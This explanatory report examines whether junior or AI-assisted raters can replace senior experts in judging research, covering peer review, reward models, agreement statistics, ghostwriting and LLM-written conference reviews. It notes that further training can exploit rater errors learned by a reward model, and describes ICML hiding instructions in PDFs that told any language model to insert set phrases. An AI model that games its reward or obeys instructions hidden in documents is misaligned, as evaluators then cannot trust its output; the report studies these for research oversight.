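# Using junior or AI-assisted raters in place of senior experts to evaluate research

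## What research raters judge and how their work is scored

In research evaluation, someone other than the authors judges whether research is sound and whether it is worth publishing, funding or acting on. Journals, conferences and funders normally look for senior experts, who have a long research record in the field, and treat their verdict as the standard. A junior rater is a student, recent graduate, postdoc or early-career researcher who evaluates research. A substitute rater is anyone, with or without AI help, whose rating is used in place of a senior expert's.

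Alignment research aims to make powerful AI systems reliably act as people intend, without unintended or harmful behaviour. *The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute's fund for such work, describes its purpose in similar terms. A researcher might write a test of whether a model is honest, or train a small model to misbehave in order to study it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that all such work relies on proxies, because nobody can safely release a dangerous system and watch whether it does harm. Someone then has to judge how much the proxy reveals about how a dangerous system would behave.

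Research is often difficult to judge. Bowkis and colleagues separate crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Almost everyone can recognise a bus in a photograph, for example, though few could write down a rule for doing so. A task is hard to supervise when it has no clear test of success and human judgment of it also errs in systematic ways. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether that did not exist, and later experiments exposed the error. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct a mistake, since an over-optimistic verdict could lead to a dangerous system being used before anyone noticed.

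AI systems now carry out some of this research themselves, so there is much more output to judge. Senior raters are scarce for two reasons. Their judgment takes years of research to acquire, and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that it usually covers only a few specialised fields. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that AI safety organisations already lack senior people to supervise juniors.

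### How peer review works

Peer review is the established way to organise such judgments. At a journal, according to *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, an editor screens each submission, invites reviewers who assess it independently, and decides whether to publish it, often after revision. Machine learning relies more on conferences, which handle thousands of papers at once. In 2025, NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 21,575 main-track papers, up from 9,467 in 2020, and accepted 24.5%. In *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the organisers count 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs, and acknowledge that recruiting on this scale makes it more likely that less experienced people will handle a paper.

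The NeurIPS handbook (2026) describes the work of reviewers and of area chairs, or meta-reviewers, the senior committee members who oversee them. Each reviewer summarizes the paper, describes its strengths and weaknesses, and lists questions for the authors. The reviewer also rates quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), then gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (absolutely certain). The area chair reads the reports and writes a first meta-review to tell the authors which concerns could decide the outcome. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) introduces this step as a pilot. After the authors reply, the area chair leads a discussion and writes a final meta-review that explains the decision.

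The handbook asks area chairs to give reviewers' comments more weight than their scores, so a rating without its written report would give them little basis for a decision. It also warns that the confidence score "may be more a measure of personality". Area chairs may overrule a unanimous set of reviewers, but their justification should then be as thorough as a full review.

### The judgments inside a rating

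An overall score mixes several judgments, and a person may be good at some of them and poor at others. One is whether the work is correct, meaning that the proof holds and the authors used their methods properly. Another is whether the evidence is sufficient for the conclusion. The reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026) put both under "quality", but correct work can still provide too little evidence for its conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each of which gives evidence that a new AI agent is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. All ten may be correct, but if they depend on the same unproven assumption about how such agents work, together they support the conclusion much less than ten independent results would.

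A result can also be important without being novel. The NeurIPS guidelines give the example of a paper showing that a linear classifier, a program that sorts data with a straight boundary, cannot separate groups whose true boundary is curved. An author could prove this rigorously and explain it well, and the result is very important, but it is not original because readers already know it or would find it unsurprising. A rater needs some familiarity with the field to recognize this, which is different from the knowledge needed to check the proof.

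A rater who judges whether a proposal is worth pursuing has to forecast, because nobody has done the work yet. Someone who checks finished papers carefully is not necessarily good at this. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers scored research proposals from 1 to 5 on the high-level idea, on the approach and overall.

Raters also differ in how they weigh criteria when giving an overall score. Two reviewers can agree that a paper is rigorous and unoriginal and still give it different overall scores because one cares more about originality. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) used 33,371 reviews from NeurIPS 2022 to fit a single rule for turning criterion ratings into overall scores. The reviewers' overall scores differed from the rule's by an average of 0.40 points, after conversion to a seven-point scale. Some of that gap may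 come from features of the papers that the criteria leave out.

### How ratings become a reward signal

Ratings of AI-produced research can also be used to train the system that produced it. In reinforcement learning, a model generates an output, receives a number called the reward signal, and is adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The most direct method would be to have a person rate every output and use the rating as the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, considered this prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

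They trained a second model, a reward model, to predict what people would say. Contractors without special expertise watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that showed the better behaviour. The reward model gives every clip a score. If two clips have scores a and b, the predicted probability that a person prefers the clip with score a is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

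Equal scores give each option a 50% predicted chance of being chosen, and scores of 2 and 1 give the higher-scored option about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Meanwhile, the system being trained learns to earn a high predicted score. With this method, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This allows for slips but does not help with a mistake that most raters share, because the reward model learns that mistake as if it were a preference, and further training can then exploit it.

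*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers apply this recipe to language models. They train the language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. A related technique, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the human comparisons without a separate reward model.

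Two recent projects apply the idea to research, and neither has a person rate outputs during training. Tong and colleagues built 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and trained a judge model to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Their 30-billion-parameter judge was correct on 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. They then used a judge of this kind to train a second model to propose research ideas. The judge compares each idea in a group with every other, and the reward is the share of comparisons the idea wins, so an idea that wins six of seven gets 0.86.

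In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a language model extracted research goals from published papers, along with ten requirements that a good plan for each goal should meet. A grader model checked new plans against those requirements, and the fraction satisfied formed the main part of the training reward. Because human experts are slow and expensive, the team used them only for the final evaluation, which took 225 hours. The experts preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70% of the goals.

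Both systems still depend on human judgment, one through citations and the other through published papers. Neither source would probably work as well for a new alignment result. The result has no citations yet, and if the task is hard to supervise, requirements drawn from earlier papers may repeat errors from those papers. A person has to rate the new work, or at least check that the automatic ratings are sensible.

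### Four yardsticks for a rater

Before anyone can ask whether a junior rater is good enough, they need a way of scoring the rater. Studies use four.

In medical publishing, the most common measure is the quality of the written review, as rated by an editor or meta-reviewer. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review of trials in biomedical journals, found that the trials mainly relied on an editor's subjective assessment or a standard rating scale. Goldberg and colleagues used a seven-point overall score, with separate ratings for how well the review showed understanding of the paper, covered what it should, supported its claims and helped the authors. This measure is easy to apply and works for any paper, but the editor may not know whether the reviewer's criticisms are right.

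Counting the errors each reviewer finds avoids that problem. Experimenters insert known mistakes, called planted errors, into a paper and record how many each reviewer reports. The count is objective, but it covers only mistakes that experimenters know how to plant, so it favours the clearly defined parts of research.

Where no answer key exists, as with alignment proposals, raters are usually scored on their agreement with experts. This method treats the experts as correct, but experts also disagree among themselves, so no rater can match all of them. The remaining method compares ratings with later results, such as whether an experiment worked or how many citations a paper drew. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing raters' judgment on finished research projects whose outcomes the raters have not seen. Citation counts are easier to collect than project outcomes, but they don't measure whether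 the research was sound, since a flawed paper can attract many citations.

The same rater can do well on one measure and badly on another. Goldberg and colleagues took ten real reviews and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755, partly by repeating the summary in other sections and copying in the paper's abstract. They randomly assigned 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers to rate either the original or the padded version. The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. A reviewer who found one of five planted errors would probably earn a higher quality rating by padding the report this way, without finding any more of the errors.

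Quality ratings can still reflect a review's substance. Goldberg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which editors rated reviews of a fictitious medical manuscript with known flaws, and the ratings correlated somewhat with the number of flaws reported. The evaluators in the padding experiment had not reviewed the papers themselves, and people who know a paper well may be less swayed by length.

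### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. If a junior rater and a senior expert reach the same accept-or-reject verdict on 76 of 100 papers, their agreement is 76%. Many studies instead use pairs of items and count how often both raters prefer the same one. The result depends on how the researchers count. Baig and colleagues estimated that experienced researchers agree with the preferences in their benchmark on 77% of 92 pairs, counting pairs whose two proposals could be scored by different people. When they used only pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83% across 50 pairs. The team had kept only confident judgments with a clear gap in scores, so both figures apply to a selected set.

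Some agreement happens by luck. Suppose the expert accepts 25 papers of 100, about the NeurIPS rate. A rater who rejects everything without reading it agrees with the expert 75% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement, of which the best-known measure is Cohen's kappa, removes this advantage:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the rater who rejects everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.75, so kappa is 0. The junior rater with 76% agreement also accepts 25 papers. Two people who each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would both accept 0.25 × 0.25 of them and both reject 0.75 × 0.75, so chance agreement is 0.625. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.36. In a choice between two items, chance agreement is normally 50%, so 77% agreement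 corresponds to a kappa of 0.54. Correcting for chance can make a large difference. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, a critique of journal publishing, cites evidence that reviewers' agreement on which papers to reject is barely above chance after this correction.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1, when one set falls exactly as the other rises, through 0 to 1, when the two move in perfect step. Here are invented scores for five papers on a six-point scale:

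| Rater | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C | Paper D | Paper E | Same score as expert | Correlation with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0% | 1.0 |

Ben scores every paper exactly one point higher than the expert does, so his scores correlate perfectly with the expert's but never match them. Goldberg and colleagues call such personal leniency or harshness miscalibration. Among the non-authors who rated reviews in their study, the variance in miscalibration was a little under half the variance in the reviews' estimated quality. How much miscalibration matters depends on how the scores are used. Ben would pick the best of the five papers as reliably as the expert, but with a pass mark of 4 he would accept paper C, which the expert would reject.

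## Reviews written by students, postdocs and language models under other people's names

Part or all of a peer review is often written by someone other than the person invited to write it, though editors and the researchers who study peer review normally treat it as that person's work. Group leaders have long passed manuscripts to their students and postdocs, and some reviewers now pass them to language models. Substitute raters are therefore already common in peer review, though editors often don't know about them.

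### Ghostwriting by early-career researchers

*Co-reviewing and ghostwriting by early-career researchers in the peer review of manuscripts* (McDowell, Knutsen and colleagues, 2019) reports a literature search and a survey on the practice. It defines co-reviewing as contributing ideas or text to a review that someone else was invited to write. Casual conversation about the manuscript does not count. Ghostwriting is co-reviewing in which nobody tells the journal's editors the co-reviewer's name. An early-career researcher is anyone who does not lead a research group independently, from undergraduates to postdocs. A new assistant professor counts as a group leader, so some of the "seniors" in the survey may have had only a short track record.

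The team searched four databases and screened 1,952 articles. Thirty-six discussed early-career researchers' involvement in peer review, mostly as a form of training. One of these, an editorial in the journal *eLife*, acknowledged that the researchers often get no credit for their help, but the team found no research article that had studied ghostwriting.

The survey ran online for a month in 2018 and drew 498 responses from 214 institutions. Postdocs made up 63% of the sample, about three quarters of respondents worked in the life sciences, and 74% were based in the United States. Future of Research, a nonprofit, distributed the survey through its blog, mailing lists and social media. McDowell and Lijek's appeal for respondents, *Help gather data and information*, presented the survey as a way to gain recognition for early-career reviewers, so it may have attracted people who felt their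 own work had gone uncredited. The team tried to check for this bias by asking more than 25 group leaders to circulate an identical survey separately, but only 12 people answered it. The survey's percentages for uncredited reviewing may therefore be too high for researchers in general.

Of all respondents, 73% had co-reviewed. The figure was 79% for postdocs and 57% for PhD students. More than a third of the co-reviewers had done so at least six times, whereas 55% of the early-career respondents had never reviewed a paper as the sole named reviewer. Co-reviewers described their experiences as follows, and could choose more than one answer:

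| What the co-reviewer did | Share of co-reviewers |
|---|---|
| Gave the group leader short comments only | 40% |
| Wrote a full report for the group leader and had no further part | 47% |
| Wrote the report; the leader edited it and submitted it under the leader's name alone | 44% |
| Wrote the report; the leader edited it and submitted it under both names | 20% |
| Wrote and submitted the report without the leader's name | 3% |

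McDowell and colleagues separately asked whether a group leader had ever withheld the respondent's name from the editors. Of the 374 people who answered, 46% knew this had happened and 32% did not know whether it had. The paper concludes that about half of respondents have ghostwritten a review. That fits the people with co-reviewing experience better than the whole sample, since the 171 who knew their names had been withheld are only about a third of all 498 respondents. The true share could be higher, because 258 people, or 52% of the sample, had written a full report and did not know of any credit for it.

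Most respondents (81%) disagreed that ghostwriting a review for one's group leader is ethically sound. But 73% considered co-reviewing itself ethical, and 95% considered it beneficial training.

Among people who knew that their names had been withheld from a review, 73% had never discussed it with the group leader. Of those who had, 43% were told that reviews do not have co-authors or that their contribution was too small. Another 39% were told that the journal barred early-career reviewers or required permission that the leader had not obtained. When respondents guessed at the causes of ghostwriting in general, their most common answer was that submission forms have no box for a second name. Only 4% of those who had discussed their own case reported a practical obstacle like this, but they had to write it in because the survey did not list it as an answer to that question.

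### What ghostwriting does to comparisons by rank

Hidden co-authors make it harder to learn from past reviews whether seniority matters. Suppose that reviews by senior experts average 4.0 on a five-point quality scale and reviews by juniors average 3.5. If juniors secretly write 30% of the reviews submitted under senior names, those reviews average 0.7 × 4.0 + 0.3 × 3.5, or 3.85. The measured gap is then 0.35 points, although the real one is 0.5. More generally, if juniors write a share g of the reviews credited to seniors,

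measured gap = (1 − g) × true gap.

The measured difference also shrinks if juniors are the better reviewers. So when a study finds little difference in review quality between ranks, the true difference could be larger and could favor either group.

This calculation relies on two unsafe assumptions, that the hidden authors are typical juniors and that the senior submits the draft unchanged. A group leader may choose the postdoc who knows the paper's methods best, and that postdoc could write a better review than the leader or the average junior. In the survey by McDowell and colleagues, 48% of those who answered knew that their group leader had always edited their work, 17% knew of at least one review that had been submitted unedited, and the rest did not know. An edited review might be better than either person would have written alone, which would make seniors look more capable than they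 are on their own.

The survey cannot be used to estimate g because it counts people, not reviews. Someone who ghostwrote once counts the same as someone who did it twenty times. It also did not measure the quality of the ghostwritten reviews. Editors evidently accepted many of them, but they believed an established researcher had written them, which may have affected how much they trusted the content. McDowell and colleagues cite one piece of evidence on quality, an experiment with openly co-reviewed reports at Elsevier journals. Editors there did not rate the reports as low quality, and more than half were considering the co-reviewers for future invitations. This is encouraging, but the experiment does not separate the junior reviewer's contribution from the senior reviewer's corrections.

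The percentages probably do not transfer to alignment research, since so many respondents were life scientists, but the problem of knowing who wrote a review does. Anyone who recruits senior alignment researchers to set the standard for a panel of juniors should ask them to confirm that they read and rated the work themselves, because otherwise the panel may be compared with other juniors.

### Co-reviewing under both names

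In supervised co-reviewing, the junior researcher still reads the manuscript and drafts the report, and the senior researcher edits it and explains the changes, but the editor receives both names. The editor can then check both people for conflicts of interest and invite the junior researcher directly next time. Senior researchers save less time the more closely they read the paper, and those who check every criticism against the manuscript save little more than the time it would take to write the report.

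Journal policies generally allow the arrangement, with conditions. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines many journals follow, requires supervisors to ask the editor before involving a student or junior colleague. IUB's *Guidelines for Reviewers*, issued for the journals of the Islamia University of Bahawalpur in Pakistan, has the same requirement and also asks reviewers to name everyone who helped.

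McDowell and colleagues argue that the permission rule can backfire. A group leader who has shared a manuscript without asking cannot name the co-reviewer without admitting the breach, so it is safest to say nothing. They recommend that every journal add a compulsory field for co-reviewers to its submission form and state that it expects them to be named. They also want leaders to give feedback on the drafts, since students who hear nothing back get little training from the work. Sherley, in *Exorcising Ghostwriting from Peer Review*, rejects this model of training altogether, arguing that learning to review should be an academic exercise kept apart from professional publishing.

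### Machine-written reviews at ICLR 2026

More recently, language models have also written reviews that appear under a reviewer's name. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the largest machine learning conferences and publishes some alignment research. It collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 meeting. ICLR announced beforehand that reviewers could use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. The organisers warned that generating a review from scratch could violate the conference's code of ethics, because the model might invent something or the reviewer might expose a confidential manuscript to it.

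ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can check them for AI-generated text. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran them through a detector made by Pangram, a company that sells such software. The detector classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, the highest of its five levels, and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a control, Emi ran it on reviews from 2022. It classified none of those as fully AI-generated and about one in 10,000 as heavily edited by AI.

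The control shows that the detector rarely mistakes purely human writing for a machine's, but not how it handles reviews that a person and a model wrote together. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They took 3,499 reviews written in 2017 or earlier and had large language models (LLMs) produce versions with varying amounts of human input. In one condition, a model expanded a human review's main points, averaging 163 words, into a report of about 679 words. On their harder test set, which used newer models and more varied instructions, Pangram labelled 92.6% of these expanded reviews as AI-written and only 5.8% as mixed. Of the human reviews that a model had only polished, it also labelled 3.1% as AI-written.

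The 21% figure therefore probably includes reviews by people who formed their own opinion and had a model write it up. It is a reasonable estimate of how many reviews were written mainly by a model, but the share in which a model also made the judgment is likely to be lower. Detection also cannot show whether the reviewer disclosed the help.

Emi believes that many reviewers let models judge the papers, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. If people had used models only to improve their wording, he argues, the scores should have been the same. But reviewers who use models may differ from those who don't. Someone in a hurry, for example, might be both more lenient and more likely to use a model. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at another conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning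 (ICML), that compared two policies. One banned language models, while the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging the work. Average scores were almost identical, at 3.31 and 3.32, which gives some reason for caution about the link between AI use and higher scores. However, reviewers under both policies broke the rules, so the experiment does not settle what happens when a model makes the judgment.

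### Detection and penalties

According to its retrospective, ICLR ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely machine-generated. The organisers did not treat a flag as proof of misconduct, and area chairs considered it alongside other signs of a poor review, such as excessive brevity. Reviewers who repeatedly submit low-quality reports lose their place in the pool for future years. In an earlier statement, ICLR had also threatened to reject the papers of reviewers whose reports contained false claims or invented references.

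This approach avoids punishing people for a detector's mistakes. Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% error rate across the 75,000 reviews of a conference such as NeurIPS 2025 would produce 2,250 wrongful accusations. The approach also allows that a machine-written review may be good. King and Worthington (2026) found in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct.

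ICML used a stricter method to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in each submitted PDF telling any language model to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. A person checked every match. The method caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. The organisers deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers.

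The trap caught only people who gave the PDF to a model and copied the answer without removing the phrases. Much more use went undetected. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. They often cited their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed. Pangram's detector classified only 52.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written. Reviewers may have used permitted grammar tools on some of the others, but even the survey figure suggests that a promise not to use AI is weak evidence that a reviewer worked without it.

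Hidden AI use also complicates tests of AI raters. Researchers often check a model's ratings by comparing them with human reviewers' scores. If similar models produced some of those scores, the model could appear to agree with humans more than it does. Two reviewers who rely on the same model may also repeat its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers. Reviews written before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, including the NeurIPS 2022 reviews that Goldberg and colleagues analysed, largely avoid this problem.

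ICLR's newer *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* offers a partial remedy for later panels. It requires anyone who uses a model to also submit their own unaided assessment and their exchanges with the model. Authors never see this first version, but the senior organisers may compare it with the final review and treat a substantial mismatch as misrepresentation. The rule still depends on honesty, since a reviewer could have a model write the first version too. If reviewers comply, organisers will have a record of what each person thought before the model contributed.

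## Whether senior reviewers write better reviews

Since the 1980s, researchers have compared ratings of peer reviews with the reviewers' age, rank and experience. They have rarely found that senior reviewers write better reviews, and at medical journals younger reviewers often did slightly better. These studies are observational. Editors had already chosen the reviewers, and editors or their software had already assigned the papers, so a gap between juniors and seniors, or the lack of one, may come from how editors pick reviewers rather than how well each group judges research.

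Seniority can mean academic rank, age or reviewing experience. These don't always go together, since a postdoc may have written more reviews than a full professor. Results have differed depending on which one a study measured.

### Ratings at medical journals

Editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, a leading journal in its specialty, rate every review from 1 to 5. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) surveyed 306 of the journal's regular reviewers about their careers and training. Over four years, these reviewers wrote 2,856 reviews of 1,484 manuscripts, and 32 editors rated the reviews. Callaham and Tercier looked for reviewer characteristics that predicted an acceptable review (a rating of 3 or more) and, among acceptable reviews, an excellent one (4 or 5).

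Academic rank, formal training in critical appraisal and experience of leading a grant-funded project predicted neither. But when years of experience since training were considered on their own, reviewers with ten or fewer had 1.66 times the odds of writing an acceptable review. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Editors found 93% of reviews acceptable, and multiplying the odds by 1.66 would raise that to about 96%.

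Younger reviewers did better before adjustment, but it is unclear whether youth still mattered after Callaham and Tercier adjusted for the reviewers' other characteristics. Their abstract lists it as a significant predictor in the adjusted analysis, but their results section does not. In the results section, reviewers at university hospitals did better on both comparisons, experience of judging grant applications predicted acceptable reviews, and editorial board membership predicted excellent ones. Members of research ethics boards did worse, and no other kind of experience or training made a difference.

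This discrepancy matters little to an editor choosing reviewers, because all the reviewer characteristics together barely predicted review quality. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, the statistical model would pick the acceptable one 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Given one excellent and one satisfactory review, it would pick the excellent one 53% of the time.

Callaham and Tercier also summarise four earlier studies, led by Stossel, Evans, Black and Kliewer:

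| Study | Reviews examined | Linked to better reviews | No clear link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stossel | A year of reviews at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* | Lower rank and reputation | |
| Evans | 201 reviewers of 131 manuscripts in internal medicine | Age under 40, a top research institution | Academic rank, leadership posts, editorial board membership |
| Black | Reviews of 420 manuscripts at the *BMJ* | Age under 40, training in epidemiology or statistics | Academic post, publication experience, time spent on the review |
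| Kliewer | A year of reviews at a radiology journal | Younger age, an academic workplace | Academic rank, years of reviewing |

Younger reviewers wrote better reviews in all three studies that measured age, and high rank did not help in any of the four studies. In Evans's model, a reviewer who was young, worked at a top institution, knew the editor personally and did not know who had written the paper had an 87% chance of writing a good review. A reviewer with none of these characteristics had a 7% chance, and only 4% of reviewers had all four. In Black's study, age and statistical training together explained 2% of the variation in quality. An editor who preferred younger reviewers on this evidence would gain very little.

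### Machine learning and software conferences

Alignment researchers publish more often at machine learning conferences than in medical journals, and these conferences have relied heavily on students as reviewers. NeurIPS, then called NIPS, recruited two groups of reviewers for its 2016 meeting. Area chairs and confirmed reviewers invited 2,064 people, most of them faculty or postdocs. Another 1,178 people, 70% of them PhD students, volunteered when they submitted their own papers. In *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2018) compared the 9,244 reviews from the invited group with the 4,430 from the volunteers.

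The volunteers scored papers about as generously as the invited reviewers, apart from a small difference on clarity. Junior reviewers reported less confidence in their scores. Disagreement within each group was also similar, but this finding is weak. Shah and colleagues could measure it only where two reviewers from the same group had both scored the same two papers, and for the volunteers they had fewer than 50 such comparisons on each criterion. They analysed the scores and not the written comments, so their results cannot show which group wrote better reviews.

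The organisers of NeurIPS 2020 found that first-time reviewers received slightly higher ratings for review quality than experienced ones. *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process* reports that selected and mentored novices at ICML that year exceeded area chairs' expectations in 30% of their reviews, compared with 14% for the main pool.

Authors also seem satisfied with junior reviewers. MSR, a software engineering conference, added junior members to its programme committee and asked authors to rate the reviews they received without telling them which ones the juniors had written. *Blended PC Peer Review Model* (2025) reports that authors considered 70% of the junior reviews good or award-worthy and 12% poor. Only 16% of respondents correctly guessed which review came from the junior member. The sample was small, with 43 ratings of junior reviews and 65 of regular ones.

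Authors are also biased judges of the reviews they receive. As *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) points out, Goldberg and colleagues found that authors were more likely to call a review helpful if it recommended acceptance. If junior reviewers at MSR were more lenient, that alone could have raised the ratings their reviews received.

If inexperienced reviewers wrote much worse reviews, review quality should have fallen as conferences grew and recruited more of them. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, tested for this at ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for language-processing conferences. They sampled 1,000 reviews from nearly every round and scored each for how much it covered, how clearly it suggested improvements and how closely it referred to the paper. They found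 no consistent decline in the median score.

This evidence is reassuring but indirect. Kuznetsov and colleagues had no data on the reviewers' experience, and better review forms or help from language models could have hidden a decline. Their scores also do not measure whether a criticism was correct.

### Telescope proposals

Astronomy is a closer comparison, because some observatories have students and professors do the same reviewing job at the same time. In distributed peer review, each team that applies for telescope time must supply a reviewer for other teams' proposals. At ALMA, a large radio observatory in Chile, each reviewer ranks ten proposals and writes comments on them. ALMA automatically rejects the proposal of any reviewer who doesn't finish, so busy professors cannot simply skip the work.

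The observatories have reached different conclusions about students as reviewers. The European Southern Observatory (ESO) tried distributed peer review alongside its normal process, with 172 volunteers and eight reviewers per proposal. Applicants then rated how helpful the comments on their proposals were. Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning*, report that more senior reviewers tended to write more helpful comments and that graduate students hardly ever wrote very helpful ones.

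At ALMA, by contrast, students' reviews were rated about as highly as those of senior researchers. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Carpenter, 2022) found that in 2021, the first year the observatory used distributed review for most proposals, applicants rated 73% of comments as helpful and gave students and senior researchers similar ratings. In the 2025 round, reviewers rated the comments instead. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) found that they considered 10% of the reviews to be of low quality, and that ratings did not depend on the writer's career stage. These raters had probably read the same proposals, since ALMA lets reviewers see each other's comments on them, so they were better placed to spot a mistaken criticism than someone who had read only the review.

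ALMA's results deserve more weight than ESO's because more than 1,000 people review in each round and their rankings decide who gets to use the telescope, while the ESO trial had no effect on anyone's telescope time. The apparent effect of seniority at ESO may also partly be an effect of expertise. Kerzendorf and colleagues found that experts on a proposal's subject rarely wrote unhelpful comments and that non-experts rarely wrote very helpful ones, and graduate students have had less time to learn about subjects outside their own projects. If so, a panel organiser could fix much of the problem by giving juniors proposals on subjects they know well.

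Although the students at ESO wrote weaker comments, Kerzendorf and colleagues found no significant evidence that juniors' grades differed systematically from those of other reviewers. They also compared two randomly drawn groups of three reviewers for each proposal. When one group placed a proposal in the top quarter, the other did so about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Members of the observatory's regular committee agreed to the same extent before their meeting. A student can evidently give a reasonable grade without explaining it well, but the standard for "reasonable" is low because the committee members often disagreed with each other.

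ALMA's change of system also allows a comparison of whole reviewer pools. Until 2019, about 150 mostly senior panellists judged the proposals in each round. Carpenter and Corvillón found that the larger, more junior pool that replaced them produced much the same broad patterns in its rankings, for instance in how well applicants from different regions did. The two pools might still have chosen different proposals. ALMA also began hiding applicants' identities when it switched, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

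### The content of junior and senior reports

Junior reviewers at 740 Elsevier journals wrote broader reports than senior reviewers did. *Measuring the developmental function of peer review* (Garcia-Costa, Squazzoni and colleagues, 2022) analysed 1.3 million reports from 2018 to 2020. The team counted how often each report used terms from a 1,565-term dictionary, which they had divided into ten categories such as methods, statistics, limitations and writing. They converted each category's count to a score between 0 and 1 based on its rank among all reports, then averaged the ten scores. They measured seniority by years since first publication, and juniors scored about 8% higher than seniors.

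The score measures what a reviewer mentioned, not whether the reviewer was right. A reviewer who wrongly calls a regression invalid gets the same credit as one who does so correctly, and longer reports are more likely to include the listed terms. Garcia-Costa and colleagues suggest that seniors may be more concise or have less time, or that juniors may be trying to impress editors who will later handle their own papers. None of these explanations implies that juniors understand the manuscripts better.

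### Leniency and influence

Many authors believe that junior reviewers are harsher. The NIPS 2016 scores gave this view little support, but data from the *Journal of Financial Economics* show that inexperienced referees recommend acceptance less often. *On the determinants of journal rejection rates* (Hrazdil, Král and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,718 people who refereed for the journal between 1994 and 2020. On average, they recommended accepting 6.6% of the manuscripts they read. None of the 472 who wrote only one report recommended acceptance, although about 31 would have at the average rate. After adjustment for publication record, age and other factors, referees with ten times as many reports as others had acceptance rates about nine percentage points higher.

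Reviewing experience had a clearer effect than seniority. Older referees were somewhat more lenient even after adjustment, but most of the differences disappeared when Hrazdil and colleagues grouped referees by years since their PhD instead of age. Referees who had published more in the journal were stricter.

These figures do not show that experience makes people lenient. The data include only each referee's totals, not how their recommendations changed over time. Editors may also have stopped inviting referees who rejected everything, or given their regular referees stronger papers. Without an independent measure of the manuscripts' quality, we cannot tell whether the newcomers were too harsh or the regulars too generous. A panel of raters should check each person's average score before applying a fixed pass mark.

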